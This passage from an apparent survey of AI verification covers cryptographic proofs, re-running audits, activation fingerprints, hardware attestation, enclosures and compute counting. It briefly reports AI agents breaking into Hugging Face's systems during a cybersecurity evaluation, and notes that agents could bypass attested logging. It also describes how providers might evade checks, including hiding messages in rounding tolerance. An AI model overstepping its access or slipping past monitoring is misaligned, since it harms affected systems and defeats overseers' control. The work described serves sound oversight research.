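DeepProve, another system from 2026, was also designed to prove every token that a model generates for a prompt. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves the model layer by layer. It needs no trusted setup, a step in which somebody creates secret numbers and has to destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Its proofs grow slowly with the size of the computation. But their security depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, for which no comparable quantum attack is known.

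For a closed model, FlashProve is the better fit, but 1,024 tokens is far too short for most conversations. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. An auditor of a public model could use Sable now. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Few providers would pay that for every answer, but a provider that serves the integer copy and keeps the prompt, the reply and the user's random number can still produce a proof months later if an auditor asks for one.

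## Can spot checks and re-running do the job at lower cost?

An auditor who has the model's weights can check inference without a cryptographic proof. The provider logs each prompt, its reply and the random seed used to generate that reply, and the auditor re-runs a random sample of these records on the same model. This takes no more computation than serving those replies a second time, and often less, because the auditor can process a finished reply in a single pass.

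### Comparing a reply with a second run

The auditor needs the seed to reproduce the random choice of tokens, because the same seed gives the same random numbers. The serving program vLLM, for example, adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest sum. Suppose the model gives "blue" a score of 5.0 and "grey" 4.6, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3 and 0.9. The sums are 5.3 and 5.5, so the reply should continue with "grey".

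Since rounding can change the token when two sums are nearly tied, the auditor can't reject a reply because one token differs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead measure how far the provider's token was from winning:

gap = (s_a + T × n_a) − (s_p + T × n_p)

Here a is the token from the auditor's run, p is the provider's token, s is the model's score, n is the random number, and T is the temperature (1 in the example), which controls how much randomness the service adds. If the provider had written "blue", the gap would be 5.5 − 5.3 = 0.2. If the two tokens were the same, the gap would be zero. The auditor averages the gap over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs on trusted machines.

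In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the provider had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it from an honest provider almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A milder shortcut, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

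Without the seed, an auditor can still check whether the tokens' average probability is about what it should be. But Karvonen and colleagues got the compressed model past this check by adjusting its temperature until the average matched. The same adjustment did not get it past the test that used the seed.

The test is weaker when the auditor has to allow for different hardware. For the largest of the three models, a tolerance wide enough for two types of GPU hid both a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a bug that replaced 1% of the model's choices with a coin toss between the two most likely tokens. Other ways of combining the gaps that give more weight to rare large ones detected both. One standard program, run with the correct settings, deviated about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. Auditors would have to make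 similar decisions about which differences to excuse.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for an audit, because an auditor who tested 300 honest batches of tokens would wrongly flag about three. Larger batches reduce the errors but make occasional cheating harder to detect. If only one reply in 100 comes from a cheaper model, its tokens hardly affect an average over many replies, so the auditor has to judge each reply separately. A reply of 300 tokens is long enough to reveal 4-bit weights but usually too short to reveal the 8-bit memory.

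### Fingerprints of the computation

The provider can give the auditor more to compare by recording some of the model's internal numbers, called activations, while the model writes the reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects small values more. Each record is encoded as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the last layer's full output for 32 tokens.

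The auditor recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ by more than slight rounding. TOPLOC accepts up to 38 such differences. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software never had more than 28. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false positives or false negatives.

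TOPLOC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error limits were chosen after looking at the errors in these same experiments. The paper also acknowledges that 8-bit and 16-bit inference are hard to tell apart, and that slight fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt may go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues developed a fingerprint that detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. It compresses all the activations at a position with a random projection instead of keeping only the largest ones, and needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

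Both kinds of fingerprint show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write a reply with a small model or by hand, then run the right model over it once and record valid activations. To rule this out, the auditor also has to use the seed to check that the right model would have chosen the same tokens.

TOPLOC has already been used outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model by reinforcement learning, with replies generated on computers that the organizers didn't control. Validators used TOPLOC to check the replies up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced them, and could save more time by checking only random batches. The project rewarded the computers' operators for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones, and the operators didn't know in advance which batches the validators would check.

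### What a tolerance lets through

These methods work well against a provider that wants to save money, but one that wants to hide something can exploit their tolerance for rounding differences. If two tokens are nearly tied, it can pick either and blame rounding, and a series of such choices can carry a secret message. As a rough illustration, suppose it can choose freely between two tokens at 2% of positions. Each choice carries one bit, so a billion tokens could carry 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. That is enough for passwords or a technical report, but far too little for the weights of a large model.

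*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to remove the tolerance by reproducing the rounding. The provider would record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it serves
- how it divides the model among its chips
- the software versions, including any custom programs
- the number of requests that the chips process together at each step

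Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The provider would also hash an intermediate result from late in the computation, since small differences often don't change the text.

Cankaya ran several language models repeatedly under fixed conditions and got bit-for-bit identical results, including on A100 chips rented from two companies. The exceptions came from certain programs for compressed weights, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

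If the auditor doesn't have the same chip, software can imitate it. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from an A100. On an H100 with a 100-token text, however, about 38% of the values in one operation differed, because NVIDIA's library used a program whose order of addition isn't public. Cankaya's program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or training.

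Exact matching can reveal changes that a tolerance hides. When Cankaya compared results from an A100 and an H100, the difference between the chips masked any effect of the number of requests processed together. On the same type of chip, that number usually changed the rounding, so an unreported request running alongside the declared ones could leave a trace in their results. But when the model processed input texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests stopped affecting the rounding and left no trace. Some providers also use software designed to give the same result for any number of requests. A regulator that wanted to detect hidden requests might therefore have to forbid such software, even though the software makes every other check easier.

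Re-running a random sample takes modest computing power. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors, or at least thirty with the overhead of imitating the GPU. If 0.1% of requests were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. But this calculation treats the requests as independent, although they come from only 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsified whole batches, the auditor would in effect have 50 samples, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

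### Who can re-run the model

All these checks require the model's weights. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can do the checks. Even without access to the seed, a user can set the temperature to zero, which makes the service always pick the highest-scoring token, and compare the reply with one from a trusted copy of the model. This can expose honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only at temperature zero. Checking normal traffic requires the provider to let users set the seed and to disclose how it picks tokens.

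For a closed model, only the developer and those it admits can re-run replies. The developer has its own reasons to do so. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen went undetected for weeks. But a developer's check of its own service gives outsiders no independent evidence. Song points out that ordinary users lack the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed. An auditor would need all three, probably on a machine that the developer also trusts not to leak them.

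### Opening random parts of one computation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a protocol that samples within a reply. The provider records every activation in a trace and publishes a Merkle root of the whole trace. The verifier then picks a few random places in the trace, and the provider opens only those.

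The verifier follows a path from the output back to the input. At each step it checks one activation against the committed weights and the activations that feed into it, then moves to one of those activations at random. Checking isolated points in the trace at random doesn't work well, because the traces of two different models tend to differ noticeably only in the later layers.

In a tiny network with the inputs 2 and 1, suppose the first activation in the middle layer is 2 + 1 = 3, the second is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1, and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A provider that wants to claim an output of 7 could report 4 instead of 3 for the first activation. The output would then pass its check, since 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. The verifier will find that the inputs give 3, not 4, if its path continues through the first activation, but will find no mismatch if the path goes through the second. One path therefore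 exposes the false value half the time, and ten independent paths would all miss it with a probability of about 0.1%.

In a large network, a dishonest provider might spread its changes so that most paths look correct. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, including adjusting the activations by gradient descent, and none evaded detection. They have no proof that every such attack fails. Their security definition covers only a provider that runs another model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one, so a slightly modified model may pass.

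In return, the provider's work takes milliseconds, rather than the minutes that earlier cryptographic proofs took, though the proofs are somewhat larger. The provider shows the verifier the selected activations and the weights that connect them, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge. Repeated audits would reveal more and more of a secret model, so the method in its present form suits public models better.

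### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs the model in its usual arithmetic and records intermediate results. After replying, it commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation are correct within limits on rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that part, so errors from earlier parts don't accumulate and the limits can stay narrow.

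With the default settings, a reply can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong, or just under half of its tokens break the rule for choosing them. Song justifies this threshold on the grounds that cheating to save money would exceed it. In a small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, substituting another model made 82% of the computation wrong, and compressing the weights to 4 bits made 68% wrong. Both shares rose to 100% when Song also counted operations that depended on wrong ones. But a provider that used a cheaper model to write 49% of the tokens would pass. A provider that did all the work honestly and then changed a few words would also pass, and a safety auditor may care more about those changes than about a provider's savings.

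Stricter limits require more samples. The default needs 315, while accepting at most 10% of wrong computation needs 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as long. The numbers are high because a hash of the provider's own commitment selects the samples, so a provider could make new commitments until the selection missed the false parts. The default has 105 samples in each of three groups, which still leaves a provider with 2⁶⁴ attempts almost no chance:

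2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

If the verifier chose the samples itself and allowed only one attempt, checking 20 per group would reduce the chance of missing a half-false computation to about one in a million.

The limits also have to fit the provider's software. Song checked 392,928 parts in honest runs of two small models, and none failed. But with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results in two types of operation fell outside the limits, by a factor of up to 31. An honest provider using those settings would fail the audit.

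FlashProve-Next does not yet require less computation than FlashProve. Its faster version took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 samples. Song has not yet shown that this version's proofs reveal nothing about the weights. The older version took more than an hour to prove a short reply with 315 samples, though on a weaker GPU. The method could compare better on large models because the number of samples doesn't grow with the model's size. However, Song ran the full prover on a 4-billion-parameter model only with far fewer samples than the guarantee requires.

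### The cost of checking one reply in a thousand

A provider can also reduce the computation spent on proofs by proving only a few replies. If a proof takes 72 times as much computation as serving the reply, as FlashProve's did, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 72 / 1,000, or about 7%, to the computation needed to run the service. At the 94-fold ratio measured under heavy load, it adds about 9%. An auditor with the model's weights could re-run the same sample with at most 0.1% more computation.

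How much protection this buys depends on the size of the service:

| Replies in the period | Replies proved | Chance of catching substitution in 1% of replies | In 0.1% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If a service with a million replies a day used another model for 1% of them, spot checks would almost certainly reveal it within a day. A small service would have to prove a larger share of its replies, or the auditor would have to wait longer for a reliable result.

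These figures hold only if the provider commits to all its replies first and someone else then chooses which ones it must prove. The provider could publish a Merkle root of the day's prompts, replies and seeds each evening, and the auditor could draw the sample the next morning. The provider could still leave false replies out of the tree, so some users would have to check that the tree includes their replies. A missing or late proof has to count as a failure. With FlashProve's strict check, the provider must also serve the integer copy of the model.

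Penalties can compensate for a low rate of checking. If a provider saves one cent each time it substitutes a cheaper model and an auditor checks one reply in 1,000, a fine of more than $10 per false reply caught makes the substitution unprofitable on average. A fine is unlikely to deter a provider that needs only one false reply and is willing to pay the fine.

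## What does proof from the hardware add, and whom must one then trust?

A verifier needs the model's weights to re-run a provider's answers, and zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than producing the answers. Hardware attestation avoids both problems because the weights stay in a protected part of the machine and the model runs in its ordinary arithmetic at close to its normal speed. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and the physical protection of the machine.

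### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier find out over a network which software a machine is running:

1. The machine goes through a measured start-up, in which each program hashes the next one before launching it. The processor combines the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite: new value = H(old value ∘ hash of the next program). A change to any program, or to their order, changes the final value.
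2. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The chip signs the register's value, the random number and any data that the running software wants to add, such as a hash of the weights. The private key for this signature never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the certificate chain. The chip's maker has a root key, which it uses to certify an intermediate key, which in turn certifies the key of each chip. The verifier needs only the maker's public root key to check every link.
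5. The verifier compares the register's value with that of software it has approved. If they match, it can send the machine confidential data.

A large model runs mostly on GPUs, so the proof must cover them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how NVIDIA fuses keys into its H100 GPUs during manufacture and how the GPU accepts only firmware (built-in low-level software) with a valid signature. For the newer Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the verifier receives one report from the main processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain has passed the check.

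Before the comparison in the last step, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the approved hash, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. The start-up measurement doesn't cover weights that the program loads later, so the approved program has to hash those itself. If an attacker takes control of the program through a security hole, its measured hash stays the same.

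### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

Evaluators often want to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, meet both demands by running the test in an enclave, a trusted execution environment that neither party can look into:

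1. The enclave starts from publicly available software and generates a pair of keys. It then attests to the software and the public key.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the evaluator encrypts the questions and the program that scores the answers.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes what it has received, then runs the test in a closed-off area where the scoring program can't interfere with the rest.
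4. It outputs a single overall score and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When users later query the model, an enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the one in the log. With each answer it supplies a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

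The last step would let users confirm that a service still runs the tested model, which they can't do with the version labels that Ristea and Mavroudis examined. Releasing only one score also limits how much information about the weights the evaluator's program could leak.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, on four CPU cores. The model generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, while the lack of a GPU raised it about 22-fold. Schnabl and colleagues expect the total overhead to fall to about a factor of five on GPUs that support attestation, and later measurements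 suggest that it could be much lower.

The protocol lets an enclave certify that a compressed copy of a model came from a certain original, but the two may behave differently, so a safety score for the copy is weak evidence about the original. On the MMLU test, the compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right and the uncompressed one got 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in other settings.

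Schnabl and colleagues mention that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had used trusted execution environments for evaluation in 2023. They consider that work less general and harder to reproduce than their own design.

They also suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that a verifier doesn't depend on one company. A developer would then have to break every enclave to get the same false score from all of them. But each enclave receives the weights and the questions, so a thief would have to break only one, and each added maker gives the thief another enclave to try.

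### How much slower is it, and do the largest models fit?

On the H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in tokens processed per second, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Measurements on two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the B300, vary more. The B300 figures come from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

| Source | Chip | Task | Slowdown |
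|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Inference | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training in 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference with default settings | 13–27% |

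The calculations themselves take no longer. In a test with large matrices, the B300 reached 99.8% of its usual speed. The delays occur where commands and data enter or leave the GPU, because the machine has to encrypt them. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving program sent the GPU about 185 commands for each round of tokens, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

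A round that had taken 4.5 ms therefore took about 6.8 ms. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by changing one setting, which stopped the program from trying to overlap transfers that the protected mode runs one at a time.

Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, and most of the B300 figures rest on single runs. But both companies reported large performance losses as well as small ones, and traced them to the same cause. Even the largest loss in the table is small compared with the overhead of FlashProve, which needed 72 times the GPU time to prove an answer.

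A protected machine can now hold very large models. As recently as April 2026, Ansari named the inability to combine several GPUs as the central limitation of attestation on AI chips. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model with 397 billion parameters on eight B200s. Together, these have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for the weights of a model with more than a trillion parameters at one byte each. For its next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA advertises the first trusted execution environment that spans a whole rack of 72 GPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes the company as saying that this protects "the world's largest proprietary models". This is the manufacturer's claim, which independent tests would have to confirm.

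Training the largest models is harder, since it takes thousands of GPUs in many machines. Asad and Grunseid measured training only within one machine. They explain that the protected mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data for another machine has to go through the main processors. A new standard for attaching devices securely could restore the direct route, but the hardware they tested doesn't support it yet.

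### Attested records of training and of agents

Attestation can make a training record more credible, because the verifier learns which software wrote it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. AICert uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip measures the system at start-up, and AICert then has it sign a record that links the training code and data to the final weights.

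When Aguirre and Millet published AICert in July 2024, it handled only fine-tuning, on Microsoft's cloud and with publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. A Trusted Platform Module also doesn't encrypt the memory of a running program, so it protects less against the machine's operator than a trusted execution environment does. They write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they say the project has yet to address poisoned data. The first claim is too strong, because a backdoor may come from the declared data itself.

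Companies have begun to apply the same idea to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by running code or using other software. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records of what an agent did. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the standard. Each record links the protected environment to the software that ran in it, the policies that applied, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used.

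OPAQUE promoted TRACE by pointing to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It argued, correctly, that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. An attested record could show that a certain control program was running, but it can only contain actions that pass through the attested software. If an agent bypassed that software, the record would be genuine but would omit the agent's most important actions. OPAQUE's chief executive, whose company would benefit from wide adoption, goes further and says that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did".

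The TRACE library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. This indicates interest, but the number of users is probably much smaller because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts an attestation relies on the chip's designer. The designer holds the root key, so it could certify a key that isn't in any chip and sign false reports with that key, either by choice or on a government's order. The verifier also relies on every chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted one could sign reports about software that never ran. Finally, the verifier relies on the firmware that takes the measurements. Ansari recalls that researchers repeatedly found flaws in SGX, an earlier protected mode in Intel's processors. When a maker fixes such a flaw, verifiers have to stop accepting reports from machines that still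 run the old version.

Physical security is the hardest of these to arrange. Engineers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines in a data center and want to keep their data from its operator. A prover that owns its data center may have years to tamper with the chips. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind, and Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's operation against such attacks.

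The vendors' own descriptions differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to Yin and Wang, the GPU only blocks outside access to that memory and doesn't encrypt its contents, which would also explain why calculations run at full speed. If Yin and Wang are right, someone who managed to tap the memory directly could read the weights.

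Yin and Wang also point out that when several B300 GPUs work together, the customer's attestation doesn't cover the software that decides how the switches between them route data, or that software's settings. The operator controls this software. A cloud customer may be willing to trust the operator with it, but a regulator who is checking the operator has less reason to.

### Enclosures, tamper evidence and open designs

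*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for cases where the verifier doesn't trust the chips' owner. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work. The proposed design, FlexHEG, puts each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with sensors. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the reports. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

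How strongly the hardware must react to tampering depends on its purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes claims about past use from promises about future use. For claims about the past, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave traces an inspector would find. A promise about the future needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because an owner who no longer cares about discovery could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chip.

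Ansari also considers tamper evidence sufficient for treaties and compares it with the inspection of nuclear material. A state with specialised laboratories could alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be economically implausible. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run.

This argument works for attacks that have to change every chip, such as disabling a counter, but less well for stolen keys. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, a prover with one stolen key can forge as many reports as it likes. The verifier can prevent this by registering every chip and expecting reports from each one. A prover with 10,000 registered chips would then need 10,000 keys to falsify all the reports.

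Enclosures don't help against a dishonest designer. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design to be open, so that rival states could examine it for backdoors, and want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. Ansari mentions destructive testing of sample chips as a further check. If inspectors cut open a few hundred randomly chosen chips, at least one would probably contain a modification present in 1% of all the chips. A backdoor built into every chip would be in the first one they opened, but they would still have to recognise it among billions of transistors.

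No one yet knows how well any enclosure would resist a determined state attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such attackers as an open problem, along with keeping the chip owner's secrets safe from the verification hardware.

### The guarantee processor

The enclosure in the FlexHEG proposal also contains a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, check a claim about them, and sign the result. Guarantee processors on different chips would exchange authenticated messages and combine their findings into one statement, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. The verifier would not learn the exact amount or any other details of the training.

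The processor could also enforce rules. It might halt a large training run unless the developer carried out certain safety tests, or stop the chip if its owner failed to install an update every few months. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states would set the rules, depending on the arrangement.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for such hardware partly because cryptographic proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI. FlashProve has weakened that argument for proofs of single answers, but it still holds for a complete proof of a large training run.

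Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to add these functions to AI chips. Building them into the chip gives the best security but takes the longest. New software or firmware would be ready soonest, but depends on the limited protection of existing machines. Another way is to add a component to existing machines, and they see the network card as a promising place for it. A card with a guarantee processor could control everything that passes between a chip and the rest of the cluster, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip.

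### Counting operations on the chip

Many proposed rules depend on how much computation went into a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs on fractions. A single chip's count is of little use for checking this. If a developer spreads a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over 10,000 chips, each performs only 10²¹, which could equally have come from many small jobs. The hardware therefore has to add up the counts of all the chips, link them to a particular model and count each operation only once.

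Ansari compares three designs for the counter:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters, as on the H100 | They are already on the chip | NVIDIA made them for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | They lie exposed across the chip, with little room for protective circuits |
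| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Engineers can concentrate on securing one boundary | If it fails, everything fails, and nobody has published how much it slows the chip |

Each security block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the block would stop part of the chip until the owner obtains a new signed licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have room for defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

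For the near future, he suggests using the existing counters where cloud providers cooperate and developing guarantee processors for international agreements. Neither would count work done on chips that lack the hardware, so a verifier would also need sensors outside the chips or some other way to find undeclared machines.

### How ready is it?

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some appear at more than one level of readiness, because a simple version may exist long before a secure one.

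| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location, chip registries, attestation as cloud companies use it |
| Needs research and development | On-chip counting of operations, attestation of AI workloads that a regulator could rely on, proofs of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
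| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically, limits on networking built into the chip |

The mechanisms that would help most with a treaty are largely the least developed. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are his own reading of the literature. He didn't test the hardware or survey experts. One of his reasons for placing attestation of AI workloads in the third group is already out of date because of the Blackwell measurements. His other reason still holds, which is that present chips can't reliably withstand an owner who attacks them physically.

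Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If the companies had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms by some point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late. Governments could require the new hardware now because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but he thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

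Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the chip. They allow 1 to 4 years for changing the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in training the most advanced models. For the second range, they assume that the stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, the old chips would stay useful for longer.

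According to Ansari, nobody had yet fabricated the FlexHEG design or the security blocks, or tested them against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but it works from outside the chip and can't read the data as a guarantee processor would. A modified network card might arrive sooner than a new chip, because a third party might be able to make it and fit it to existing machines. But the machine's owner could detach the card more easily, so it would probably need to be sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip.

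## How could a verifier know that no training run was hidden?

A developer could prove every detail of a training run on half of its chips and use the other half for a run it never declares. The proofs would still be genuine, because they concern only the declared work. To rule out a hidden run, the verifier needs coverage, the assurance that the developer has declared all of its computations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the verifier's task in two. The verifier has to establish that known data centers did no undeclared work and that no unknown ones exist. A developer hiding a training run will put it wherever detection is less likely, so strict checks at known sites achieve little if nobody looks for unknown ones. Baker and colleagues limit the task to detecting uses of thousands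 of AI chips over several months.

### Shavit's framework

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that covers both parts. It relies on the fact that a large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip. Each chip holds a fragment of the weights and updates it at every step, so the memory of any chip in a training run contains a trace of that run. The framework works like this:

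1. At random moments, built-in software pauses the chip, copies the fragment of weights to the owner's storage and hashes it. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a training transcript for every run, including small ones, because an inspector can't tell from one fragment how large the run was.
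3. An international body tracks each chip from the factory to its owner and enters it in a register. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching transcript. The two sides test it on a small isolated cluster that both trust, so the data and weights stay confidential.

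A missing chip, a broken seal or a hash without a valid transcript would be evidence of a violation.

Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a party that would like to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Because it needs to appear compliant, random inspections can deter it, and refusing to admit inspectors counts against it. The assumption fits a company that fears prosecution or a state that wants its rivals to keep to an agreement, but not a state that has decided to leave the agreement, since it loses nothing if inspectors find a hidden training run.

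### How many chips the inspectors must visit

Only some of an owner's chips take part in a hidden run, and some of those may not have logged anything since it began. The chance that one inspection finds a trace of the run is therefore

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)).

H is the amount of computation in the run, a is what one chip can do per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. The first factor is the share of chips that the run needs. The second is the chance that a chip has logged at least once during an inspection period of Tₘ days, if it logs f times a day on average. To find a trace with probability p, the inspectors need

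ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

inspections, spread over the length of the run.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. It hides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year, which needs 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 3,170 chips, or 3.2% of the total. If each chip logs once every ten days on average, the chance that it logs at least once in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. The chance q that inspecting a random chip reveals the run is therefore 3.2% × 95%, or about 3%. A 90% chance of detection takes ln 0.1 / ln 0.97 ≈ 76 inspections a year, or six or seven a month.

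Finishing faster wouldn't help the company hide the run. With all 100,000 chips, it could finish in under 12 days, but about 69% of the chips would log something in that time. Six inspections would have a 99.9% chance of finding a trace.

Logs from before a run crosses the legal threshold don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before crossing it. The 10²⁶ FLOP in the example therefore include only the training past the threshold. If the threshold is also 10²⁶ FLOP, the calculation covers runs of at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch smaller violations, a verifier can set a lower threshold for its own sampling.

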